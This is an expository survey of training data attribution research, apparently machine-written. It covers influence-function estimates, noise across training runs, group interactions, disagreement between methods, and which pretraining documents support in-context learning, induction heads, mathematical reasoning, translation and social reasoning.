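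In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which changes when the data changes. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts this distribution only very slightly. Earlier studies had found that influence functions are poor at predicting the result of removing a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the noise in training would hide such a small effect even if the estimates were right, so this finding doesn't show that they are wrong.

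The number of runs needed is easy to estimate. Let $\delta$ be the effect of removing the documents and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the loss between runs on identical data. With $n$ runs on each corpus, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the effect to be twice that size, we need

$$n \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the invented corpus at the start, removing one glossary raised the loss by 0.003. If runs vary by 0.01, it would take 89 runs on each corpus to detect this increase reliably. Removing enough glossaries to raise the loss by 0.03 would cut this to one run on each, plus a few more to measure how much runs vary. This is a good reason to test documents in groups.

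Averaging results over training runs can also hide the effect of removing documents. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and found examples whose removal greatly changed how much the results varied between runs but hardly changed the average result. Their experiments did not include language models, but the idea fits abilities that only some runs acquire. If removing certain documents reduced the number of runs that learned to copy sequences from nine in ten to five in ten, that number would be more informative than the average loss.

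The scores also vary between training runs. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions, TRAK and TracIn select noticeably different examples when only the order of the training data changes. A document that ranks near the top in one run may therefore rank much lower in another, so it makes sense to compute scores for several runs before retraining based on them.

### Why group effects are not sums

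Testing documents in groups deals with noise but makes the predictions worse. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, and this ignores any overlap between them. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of documents. Write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ for the direction in which document $i$ moves the parameters, and $H_f$ for the curvature of the target measure. Removing a group $S$ then changes the loss on the query by approximately

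$$\sum_{i \in S} I(z_i) + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j$$

where $I(z_i)$ includes the factor $1/N$. Adding the same documents reverses the sign of the first sum but not of the second. For two documents that move the model in similar directions, the second sum is usually positive. Removing them then hurts more than their scores suggest, and adding them helps less.

Suppose two identical glossaries each have a score of 0.001, and each term in the second sum comes to 0.0002 after multiplying by $1/2N^2$. Removing one glossary raises the loss by 0.0012. Removing both raises it by 0.0028 (0.002 plus four terms of 0.0002), more than twice as much. Adding one copy lowers the loss by 0.0008, but adding two lowers it by only 0.0012.

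Heo and colleagues compared this estimate with retraining on six small tasks, mostly image classification, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. The estimate predicted the order of the groups better than the plain sum on all six tasks, and raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67. On the harder tasks, the plain sum's correlation was close to zero.

They also chose 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. The examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random examples and 66.9 for examples chosen with the correction for overlap. On a set of school mathematics problems, the highest-scoring examples gave 19.4 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for random ones. This was fine-tuning, not pretraining, but the same problem could affect a continued-pretraining test. If the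 top documents do no better than random ones, the model may be learning the same thing from all of them. A researcher can check for this by removing near-duplicates from the list and running the test again.

### Surface features and disagreement between methods

Jiao and colleagues show that badly designed tests can hide how much a method relies on surface features. In one of their tasks, a method has to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The attribution methods did much worse when the harmless set included polite refusals of toxic requests, which share the unsafe examples' subject and style but teach the opposite behaviour. Jiao and colleagues also object that methods could score well on earlier tests of tracing facts by matching shared words, so they paraphrased part of the data to remove that overlap.

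The same idea works for a retraining test. If the top documents for headline labelling are lists with a label on each line, the comparison run could omit lists with the same layout but random labels. A larger drop in performance from removing the real lists would suggest that the link between item and label matters, not just the layout.

Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on all their tasks. On some, simple alternatives such as an ordinary text classifier matched or beat the attribution methods. But two methods can score equally well on a benchmark and still select different documents.

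*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) directly compared how 12 attribution methods rank training documents. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate embedding models and shared words. The paper applied them to 35 fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 1,000 training documents for each model. Methods in the same family produced moderately similar rankings, but there was little agreement between families, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

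They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods were from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word-based and embedding methods. The models were fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters, and agreement could be different in pretraining.

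Because the methods agree so little, someone with a claim to defend can try several and report the one that supports it, as Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge. Choosing the method before seeing any rankings is safer. Where two methods disagree, training on each list separately will show which one contains documents that change the behaviour, whereas averaging the lists is pointless.

### Five questions about the evidence

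Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions about an attributed ability, each of which needs its own evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues' study of grammar and facts answers only some of them.

1. Which data contributed? Influence scores give an estimate, for a stated target measure and a stated change to the data. K-FAC's top ten for reflexives is an answer of this kind. It does not show that the same sentences would be useful in later training.
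2. What might explain the contribution? Here a researcher reads the documents and compares rival explanations, such as wording and structure. Masculine pronouns near "boy" are a plausible explanation for some of the reflexive results, but a pattern that makes sense to a reader need not be the one the model relied on.
3. Does the relationship predict anything new? The researcher makes a prediction and checks it on cases that played no part in forming the explanation. One could predict from the pronoun explanation which new sentences will score highly. Even if that succeeded, it would be a forecast of scores and not of what happens when the data change.
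4. Does changing the data help? This takes a controlled comparison that measures the target ability and others. Filtering out reflexive sentences lowered accuracy from 75.0 to 49.9 per cent, so that change clearly mattered. A successful change still doesn't prove that the reason for trying it was correct, or that it would work on another corpus.
5. How does the data shape the model's computation? An answer has to connect the documents to something inside the model, and that to the behaviour, with separate evidence for the connection. Sindlinger and colleagues did not look inside their models. Work on induction heads comes closer because it traces a known component, but even a correct account of the mechanism would not identify the best text to train on next.

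Researchers need not answer these in order. Someone can find that a change to the data works long before anyone understands why.

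## The documents behind in-context learning

Researchers have traced in-context learning more fully than any other emergent ability. Han and colleagues looked for documents that help a trained model use the demonstrations in a prompt, and found that these documents contain relatively many rare words. Many researchers think components called induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. Chen and colleagues looked for documents that help these heads form, and found that the documents are very repetitive. Whether the two findings conflict depends partly on what counts as in-context learning.

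### Searching for helpful text

Han and colleagues used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT and six classification tasks, such as detecting spam among text messages. They searched 2.5 million slices of the corpus, about 5 billion tokens or 3 per cent of the whole. Their target measure was the loss on the correct label after a prompt with four demonstrations of each label.

Their method, ORCA-ICL, works in rounds:

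1. Take 500 examples of the task, balanced across the labels, add up their losses and compute the gradient at the original parameters $\theta_0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on every slice, also at $\theta_0$, and score the slice by the cosine between the two gradients.
3. Select the 400 slices with the highest scores.
4. Train the original model on these slices in a single pass, which gives new parameters $\theta_1$.
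5. Compute the task gradient again at $\theta_1$, compare it with the slices' gradients at $\theta_0$, and select another 400.
6. Go back to the original model, train it on everything selected so far, and repeat from step 5 with the resulting parameters.

In round $i$, the score of a slice $w$ is therefore

$$\cos\Big(\nabla L(w;\theta_0),\ \nabla \sum_{(x,y)} f(x,y;\theta_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $f$ is the loss on the correct label $y$ of example $x$. Five rounds select up to 2,000 slices. Training on them in batches of 16 takes 125 steps.

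The later rounds can correct an unbalanced first selection. Suppose the first 400 slices mostly make the model more likely to answer "spam". After training on them, the model's largest errors are on genuine messages, so the new task gradient favours text that makes "spam" less likely. The original model's gradient would have kept favouring text that makes "spam" more likely.

ORCA-ICL ignores curvature, so it shares the weaknesses of plain gradient similarity. To save computation, Han and colleagues processed slices in groups of four and gave all four the same score. A selection of 400 slices therefore reflects only about 100 separate scores, and it can include a useless slice because the others in its group raised the shared score.

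To test the selection, they trained the original model on the selected slices and compared it with models trained on equal amounts of random text. The table gives the accuracy when the search and the test used the same task. The ranges are standard deviations over five random selections.

| Task | Demonstrations, selected text | Demonstrations, random text | No demonstrations, original model | No demonstrations, selected text |
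|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 83.2% | 75.9 ± 1.6% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| News topics | 75.4% | 73.8 ± 0.4% | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| Coherence of stories | 67.5% | 65.3 ± 1.5% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| Spam messages | 64.7% | 46.6 ± 4.2% | 44.4% | 43.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66.7% | 66.0 ± 1.4% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Answers about tweets | 61.3% | 61.3 ± 0.8% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The selected text beat random text by more than one standard deviation on four of the six tasks. It produced no general improvement without demonstrations, so it did not simply teach the model the tasks. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. Text selected for the news-topic task raised accuracy on the spam task to 59.2 per cent, and five of the six selections improved at least three tasks.

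Part of the large gain on spam may come from correcting a bias toward one label. The original model scored only 45.1 per cent with demonstrations, which is worse than guessing between two labels, so it was probably choosing one of them far too often.

Han and colleagues also reported the best result from one to five rounds, but an average for random text. If five results differed only by chance, the best would lie about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. The gains on film reviews, news and spam are about four standard deviations, so reporting the best round cannot explain them. The gain on stories is only 1.5 standard deviations, so it may well be luck.

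Each search took about a week on 32 GPUs. The tasks were all classification, so it is unclear whether the same text would help a model learn to translate or write from demonstrations.

### What the selected text had in common

Han and colleagues next looked for differences between the selected text and random slices. They compared topics using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are after a language model has turned them into vectors. On five tasks, the selected text was no closer to the task than random text, and on film reviews it was further away. The model apparently did not need text about spam to get better at spam detection.

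For word frequency, they ranked the tokens in each slice from most to least common and fitted a line to the logarithms of frequency $F$ and rank $r$:

$$\log F(r) \approx c - s\log r$$

If the Zipf coefficient $s$ is 1, the tenth most common token occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and if $s$ is 0.8, about a sixth as often. The selected text had a lower coefficient on all six tasks, so rare tokens made up more of it.

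The last comparison concerned context. A token is usually easier to predict from more preceding text, and Han and colleagues measured the improvement as

$$\text{IG}(l,s) = L_s - L_l$$

Here $L_s$ is the average loss when tokens have $s$ preceding tokens on average, and $L_l$ is the loss with the longer context $l$. They kept $s$ at 128, increased $l$ from 256 to 1,024, and computed the losses with a smaller OPT model. The selected text gained less from the longer context than random text did, and the gap widened as $l$ grew.

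This is surprising, because a prompt with demonstrations is itself a long context the model has to use. Han and colleagues suggest that the selected text contains distracting passages, which force the model to learn which earlier text matters. But the gain would also be low if the earlier text were irrelevant, and they acknowledge that such text could be difficult without being useful.

One slice selected for the spam-detection task contained an article about a virtual-reality headset. Unusual tokens such as "Odyssey" and "AMOLED" occurred several times in the article, so a model trained on it could learn to reuse words from earlier in a text. Han and colleagues caution that such patterns are sparse and hard to judge by eye.

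All three findings are correlations. Training a model on new text chosen for its rare words or difficult context would show whether either trait causes the improvement. Han and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

### Rare and clustered items in synthetic data

An earlier experiment did control the data directly, though with images instead of text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a final character whose label the model had to predict. They used a collection of 1,623 characters with 20 drawings of each.

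Every character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times, so the model could also find its label in the sequence. Another character also appeared three times, so choosing the most frequent label would not work.

Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the characters were new to the model and were randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, so the model could find the answer only in the sequence. In the other, the final character was familiar but did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on memory.

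A higher share of bursty sequences improved learning from context and weakened memorisation. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects. Giving a character different labels in different sequences and using more varied drawings also favoured learning from context. All these changes make memorisation harder or less useful while leaving the answer in the sequence.

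Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others. As this imbalance grew, models became worse at learning from context. But when the Zipf coefficient, which measures the imbalance, was about 1, close to that of many natural languages, models could learn from context and also memorise characters, though only the common ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, failed to learn from context on the same data, so the architecture matters too.

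These results are consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that a flatter distribution favours in-context learning. However, Chan and colleagues changed the distribution over the whole training set, whereas the OPT study measured it within each slice. The synthetic sequences also already consisted of items and labels, much like a prompt with demonstrations. The experiment shows how data can push a model towards using its context, but not which features of ordinary text have that effect.

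### Phrases that follow the same template

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes parallel structures as one source of in-context learning. These are pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a common template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a few lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". They occur often in ordinary text. Each phrase works a little like a demonstration for the other, even though the text has no labels or stated task.

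They detected these pairs with a small version of the single-step training test. Let $c$ be the start of the later phrase and $x$ its last token. They trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase, which changed its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and computed

$$\alpha = \log p_{\theta'}(x \mid c) - \log p_\theta(x \mid c)$$

For example, if training on "mortality rates again in 2015" raised the probability of "2013" from 0.02 to 0.03, $\alpha$ would be 0.41. To save computation, the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. The resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with those from separate training steps.

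They then took the highest-scoring pairs, replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. The nine test tasks included changing verb tenses, classifying synonyms and antonyms, and copying. The table gives average accuracy in percentage points above guessing.

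| GPT-2 parameters | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures damaged | Parallel structures damaged, repeats spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 22.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 31.8 |

Damaging parallel structures reduced accuracy by an average of 51.1 per cent across the four model sizes, compared with 1.5 per cent for damaging random tokens. The models had mainly lost the ability to learn from the prompt. They could still learn the tasks by fine-tuning, and after training on 128 examples, their accuracy was within half a point of the control models'.

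The loss from damaging parallel structures fell with model size, from 77 per cent in the smallest model to 38 per cent in the largest, which the average does not show. The average for random tokens also combines different results, a 23 per cent loss in the smallest model and improvements in the two largest.

In the last column, the researchers did not alter pairs that end with the same two tokens. Accuracy still fell by 37.9 per cent on average, so exact repetition explains only part of the effect. Even copying became 81.8 per cent less accurate, although the text still contained the exact repeats from which models should learn it. This suggests that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. In the largest model, however, keeping the repeats reduced the loss of accuracy by more than half.

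The researchers also replaced tokens that depended on distant context but did not belong to a parallel structure. In-context learning performance fell by 17.5 per cent, so disrupting the use of distant text in general does not fully explain the main experiment's result.

A more serious problem is that random replacements train the model to expect the pattern to fail, as well as removing it. The researchers chose this method because an existing model would probably keep its ability if they merely stopped training it on parallel structures. The experiment therefore shows that training on text that violates these patterns can destroy in-context learning. It is weaker evidence that the patterns created the ability, because testing that would require training new models from the start without them.

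### The text behind induction heads

Chen and colleagues came closer to that test with Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Their method, mechanistic data attribution, uses EK-FAC to estimate how each training sequence affects one attention head. For an induction head, they estimate the effect on how strongly the head promotes the correct next token when a random sequence repeats.

For the smallest model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when the main induction head formed, and selected the top 100,000. In some runs they deleted these sequences, by keeping them in the training order but ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies. Deleting the sequences slowed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Making the same changes to random sequences did not have these effects.

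The selected text included LaTeX, program code and database rows. One of the best examples was an XML file of colour settings, with the same tags around each encoded value. Another consisted almost entirely of the string "Aczg" repeated. Such a document gives the model constant practice at continuing a pattern, but a filter for high-quality text might well remove it.

However, the heads seem to depend on more than repeated fragments. Chen and colleagues also tried text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected sequences and a similar entropy and subject area, but the selected sequences had a stronger effect. In the larger OLMo 2 models, which they did not retrain, the highest-scoring text looked more abstract, with tables of months and values or lists built on one phrase.

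The selected documents affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. Although influence was concentrated in a small share of the sequences, the heads reached a similar final strength after deletion and repetition. They continued to grow when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95 per cent of the sequences. Useful sequences were spread evenly over the period studied, and those from earlier or later steps also worked in the middle of the transition. This suggests that heads form once a model has trained on enough repetition, and that no particular document is necessary.

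Tracing a single head can miss some of this resilience. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads grew stronger when others weakened, and one almost entirely stopped acting as an induction head. This did not happen in the 14-million-parameter model, where text selected for one induction head also strengthened the others. That is evidence that the method found text that supports copying in general.

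### How much of in-context learning is copying

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning in the same runs, as the difference in loss between late and early tokens on Wikipedia text:

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - \text{mean}(L_{0:50})$$

A more negative score means that the model benefits more from context. When the researchers strengthened induction heads by repeating documents, the score became more negative, and when they weakened the heads, it became less negative. They regard this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else could affect both. For instance, repetitive documents may train other components that also use context.

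There is a further problem with what the score measures. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 1 billion parameters, both trained on Pythia's corpus. One was trained normally. The other was trained without the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same sequence, which removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal. The text was the same for both models, but training rewarded copying much less in the second.

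The model with less training in copying was 66 per cent less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing those of Greece and China, the two models scored almost the same, at 19.5 and 20.6 per cent. Some of the normal model's correct answers were copied from the demonstrations. When Şahin and colleagues excluded demonstrations that contained the right answer, the model with less training in copying scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1 per cent.

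Yet a score based on early and late tokens, like the one Chen and colleagues used, improved suddenly in the normal model and got worse in the other model. This score mainly detects copying, because so many tokens in ordinary text repeat earlier ones. The retraining tests on Pythia therefore link repetitive documents to copying from context, but not to tasks like naming a new capital.

The altered model still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the result does not show that they are useless for such tasks. The main comparison is also limited to one run of each kind, although Şahin and colleagues trained supplementary runs with other seeds.

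Text that looks suitable for teaching a model to go beyond copying may not do so. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested this on SmolLM2, a small open model that tended to copy the ending of the closest match in its prompt when it should have composed an answer. The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version on a further billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it. The model kept copying as before, but training on a mixture with 3 per cent synthetic text quickly made it favour composing.

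They also penalised attention to the copied ending in a smaller SmolLM2 model. This suppressed the heads responsible for copying but did not produce the right answer, since stopping the copying does not give a model the other ability if it lacks it.

### Rare words and repetition

The traits that Han and colleagues found do not rule out repetition, because repetitive text could score low on both of their measures. A slice with 64 different tokens that each occur 32 times is extremely repetitive, but its Zipf coefficient is zero because every token is equally common. If the same pattern recurs every 50 tokens, a context of 128 tokens is enough to reveal it, and a longer context adds little. Han and colleagues did not count repetitions, so it is unknown how repetitive their selected text was.

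Another difference is that Han and colleagues traced the loss on labels in a finished model with 6.7 billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues traced one attention head as it formed, in models at least 40 times smaller. A finished model can already copy, so it may have more to learn from difficult text.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how rarity and repetition interact. They described repetition by two numbers. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by B. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often B also follows the repeated A. They generated text with 60 combinations of $P_A$ and $P_B$ and trained a small two-layer model on each.

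Induction heads formed only when the combination was high enough. The fitted boundary was

$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

B has to follow again about 37 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of tokens repeat in this way, and about 89 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent do. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, which may be why files with rigid formats are so useful. In XML, for example, an opening tag strongly predicts what comes next.

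Aoyama and colleagues then varied the distribution of tokens in fully synthetic data. With very frequent and reliable repetition, heads formed whether the distribution was uniform, bell-shaped or skewed like natural language, with a long tail of rare tokens, as long as each token depended on the one before it. With very little repetition, they never formed. Near the boundary between these cases, heads formed only when the distribution was skewed and the data contained groups of tokens that behaved alike. Repetition is therefore the main requirement for copying, but the distribution can matter when repetition is near that boundary.

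In natural text, raising the share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads grow faster and stronger, but they did not appear sooner. When only 30 per cent of passages had such pairs, no heads formed. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that heads kept growing while 95 per cent of the training sequences were ignored, because the ignored sequences were chosen at random and the remaining text was just as repetitive.

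The time at which heads appear depended mainly on how much text the model processed per step. For batches of $B$ sequences with $C$ tokens each, Aoyama and colleagues predict the number of steps as

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

This formula closely matched models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and for Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, it gives about 390 steps. The smallest model that Chen and colleagues studied, with 14 million parameters, made the transition much later, between steps 1,200 and 2,000. Such a small model may need longer than the formula predicts, so the best period for tracing may differ between tiny and larger models.

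Neither the formula nor the boundary explains which text helps a model infer a task from demonstrations after it has learned to copy. Tracing both copying and label prediction to training documents, in the same model at an early and a late checkpoint, would show whether the useful text depends on which ability is traced, the stage of training, or both.

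## The documents behind reasoning, factual recall and translation

Researchers have also traced mathematical reasoning, factual recall, translation and social reasoning, though less thoroughly than in-context learning. Most of these studies report which documents score highly and what they contain. Hardly any include retraining without those documents, so their explanations are less well supported than the one for induction heads.

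### Shared themes and word order

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential documents become more abstractly related to a query as models grow. With the reply about shutdown, for instance, the top documents for smaller models shared words with the reply, while those for larger models shared its theme. For some of the more sophisticated behaviours, the top sequences made sense only for the largest models. The most abstract matches came mainly from the middle layers.

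Influence was also spread over many sequences. A few scored far higher than the rest, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of texts.

They also found that, surprisingly, influence fell almost to zero when a document contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. Suppose a model completes "The first president of the United States was" with "George Washington". Because the model only ever predicts the next token, it gets practice at predicting the name from pages that mention the office first. A page that mentions the name first gives it practice at predicting the office instead, which is a different task.

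The two findings are hard to reconcile. A story about a lonely computer can support a reply that shares almost none of its wording, yet a sentence that states the relevant fact may contribute almost nothing if its two halves are in the reverse order. Both results may omit some influence, because Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and left out the attention parameters.

### Answers and methods in mathematical questions

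A model that solves (7 − 4) × 7 might recall 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 from its training text, or it might apply a general method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of either by comparing the documents that influenced mathematical answers with those that influenced factual answers. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data.

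Each model got 40 mathematical questions, 20 from each of two tasks. Both models calculated the slopes of lines through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose tasks on which the model had answered at least 80 of 100 test questions correctly. Another 40 questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the model got half of these wrong.

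The researchers sampled the corpus by drawing six slices from every training batch, which gave them 5 million slices of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They used EK-FAC to score every slice against each of the model's answers, including any written-out working.

A long or unpredictable answer has more loss to reduce, so raw scores are hard to compare between questions. Ruis and colleagues therefore divided each score by the answer's information content:

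$$\frac{I(z)}{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the loss on the whole answer, summed over its tokens and measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A document estimated to raise an answer's log-probability by 0.02 scores 0.001 per nat if the loss on that answer is 20 nats, and 0.004 if it is 5 nats.

A document that helped with one question often helped with others from the same task. Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million slices for every pair of questions. Scores for questions from the same task were clearly correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for the larger model's slope questions. Scores were not clearly correlated for most pairs of factual questions or for questions from different mathematical tasks. We would expect this pattern if the models learn from the documents a method that works for any numbers.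 The reported p-values, all below 4 × 10⁻⁸, add little evidence, because with 5 million slices even a correlation of 0.0025 would be that significant.

The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its top 500 slices, the top 0.01 per cent. They used another language model to find candidates and checked them by hand. They found the answers to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, which were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. For mathematical questions, they found answers only twice with the smaller model, both times with parts of the answer in separate documents, and never with the larger one.

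For the slope questions, many of the top slices instead showed how to calculate a slope. One contained a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. For the smaller model, such slices were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions, and for the larger model, they were in the top 100 for all 20. The researchers identified only 20 different slices of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Eight of them accounted for all 51 appearances in the larger model's lists, so each helped with about six questions on average.

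Code was also over-represented in the rankings for mathematical questions. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of the top slices as its share of the corpus would predict, and other sources of code supplied about twice as many. But the same was true at the bottom of the rankings, among the slices that most hindered the answers. Gradient size alone can't explain this, because the researchers had corrected for it. Some code apparently helps and some hurts, so the result is not a reason to add code in general. Ruis and colleagues leave open what distinguishes the two kinds.

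### Objections to the procedural explanation

Questions from the same task look alike, so the correlations could reflect a shared format instead of a shared method. To check this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that resemble the real ones but need no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" They mostly found no correlation between the control questions. They attribute most of the correlation between the real questions to the procedure, and some of it to the format of the steps.

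The control is weaker than it sounds because the scores are for the answers, and the answers differ in format. In the printed examples, the smaller model answers a real slope question in five numbered steps, with labelled coordinates and differences, but answers the control question in a few plain sentences. A stricter control would keep the numbered steps and labels but change the calculation.

The same example shows a problem with tracing a whole answer. The fifth step supposedly multiplies the ratio by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", but the value stays at −1. The final answer is correct even though this step makes no sense. Documents that make such a step more likely get credit along with those that teach the right method.

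Ruis and colleagues also raise the objection that the model might depend on documents so rare that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. In that case, the answers could be highly influential in the full corpus. They consider this unlikely, partly because the answers to many steps were in the sample but did not rank highly. This argument is strongest for arithmetic, where they found steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 questions. They found only three such steps across all the slope and equation questions.

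For arithmetic, very common documents are a bigger worry than rare ones. A fully trained model probably predicts 7 − 4 = 3 almost perfectly, so any one page containing that calculation would score low even if the model had memorised the answer from thousands of such pages. The model may therefore have memorised answers that are absent from the top 500 documents. Memorisation can't easily explain the results for slopes, though, since a model is unlikely to have memorised the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47).

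The researchers also left out the attention parameters and the data used to fine-tune the models after pretraining. They acknowledge that some kinds of reasoning may take place in the attention heads. They traced only tasks the models could already do reliably, which limited them to simple mathematics.

Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC by retraining, but only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which required arithmetic, then removed some examples and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. Accuracy fell to 38 per cent without the 2,000 highest-scoring examples, compared with 43 per cent without 2,000 chosen by gradient similarity and 57 per cent without 2,000 chosen at random. This is reasonable evidence that the scores can identify documents that affect accuracy. But nobody has retrained Command R without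 the pages on slopes, and Ruis and colleagues describe such a test on even part of the pretraining data as extremely expensive.

Later work has extended the idea but hasn't repeated the trace. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that mathematics examples can help with code and code examples with mathematics, especially when the mathematics is difficult or the code is easy. It too left out the attention parameters. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters did better at language, code and commonsense reasoning if they first trained on abstract, structured data. Such data can't directly supply facts, so the result supports the claim that practice with procedures is useful by itself. But because the data was artificial and used at the start of training, the result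 doesn't show that web pages about slopes taught Command R to calculate them.

### Accidental translations in web text

Translation is easier to study this way because its most obvious source, a sentence beside its translation, is easy to recognise. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, could translate without being trained specifically to do so. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) describes a search of 780 billion tokens of PaLM's training data for text in more than one language.

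About 1.4 per cent of the natural-language training examples were bilingual. They contained more than 30 million pairs of translated passages between English and 44 other languages. To check the quality of these translations, the researchers trained ordinary translation systems on them. These systems performed about as well as systems trained on equal amounts of data from WMT, a standard collection for machine translation.

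The pairs also showed how translations are laid out in web text. Prompts based on these layouts, with no examples included, improved PaLM's translations out of English by an average of 14 points on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference. The improvement is evidence that PaLM had learned to associate these layouts with translation. It doesn't show that PaLM learned to translate from the pairs, since a familiar layout could also bring out an ability learned from other text.

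The researchers tested this more directly by removing text from the training corpus of smaller models, and concluded that bilingual text and translation pairs partly explain the ability to translate. Ordinary text in each language may explain some of the rest. Ruis and colleagues found Spanish and Portuguese pages among the most influential documents for facts that their models produced in English, so what a model learns in one language can be useful in another even when no page contains both. However, that finding concerns facts, and matching whole sentences across languages may require more.

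Like counting words in a corpus, this method needs no gradients, so the researchers could apply it to a far larger model than anyone has traced with influence functions. But it only finds the kind of document they thought to look for.

### Mapping social reasoning onto kinds of text

It is much less obvious what to look for with social reasoning, so *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared whole categories of text. This experimental study is by much the same group as the position paper on using attribution to guide pretraining. The researchers considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents by topic and format and averaged the scores within each category.

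They used OLMo3-7B, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, and an existing scheme with 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 categories. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
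| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge (school science) | MMLU STEM |

SocialIQA and MMLU Social Sciences depended on different text, which suggests that social reasoning draws on more than knowledge about society. Across the 576 categories, the correlation between their average scores was 0.06. SocialIQA's correlations with the two science benchmarks were 0.09 and 0.22, while the correlations among the other three benchmarks were between 0.76 and 0.86. Text about literature and social life helped with SocialIQA but hurt performance on the other three, which benefited most from documentation.

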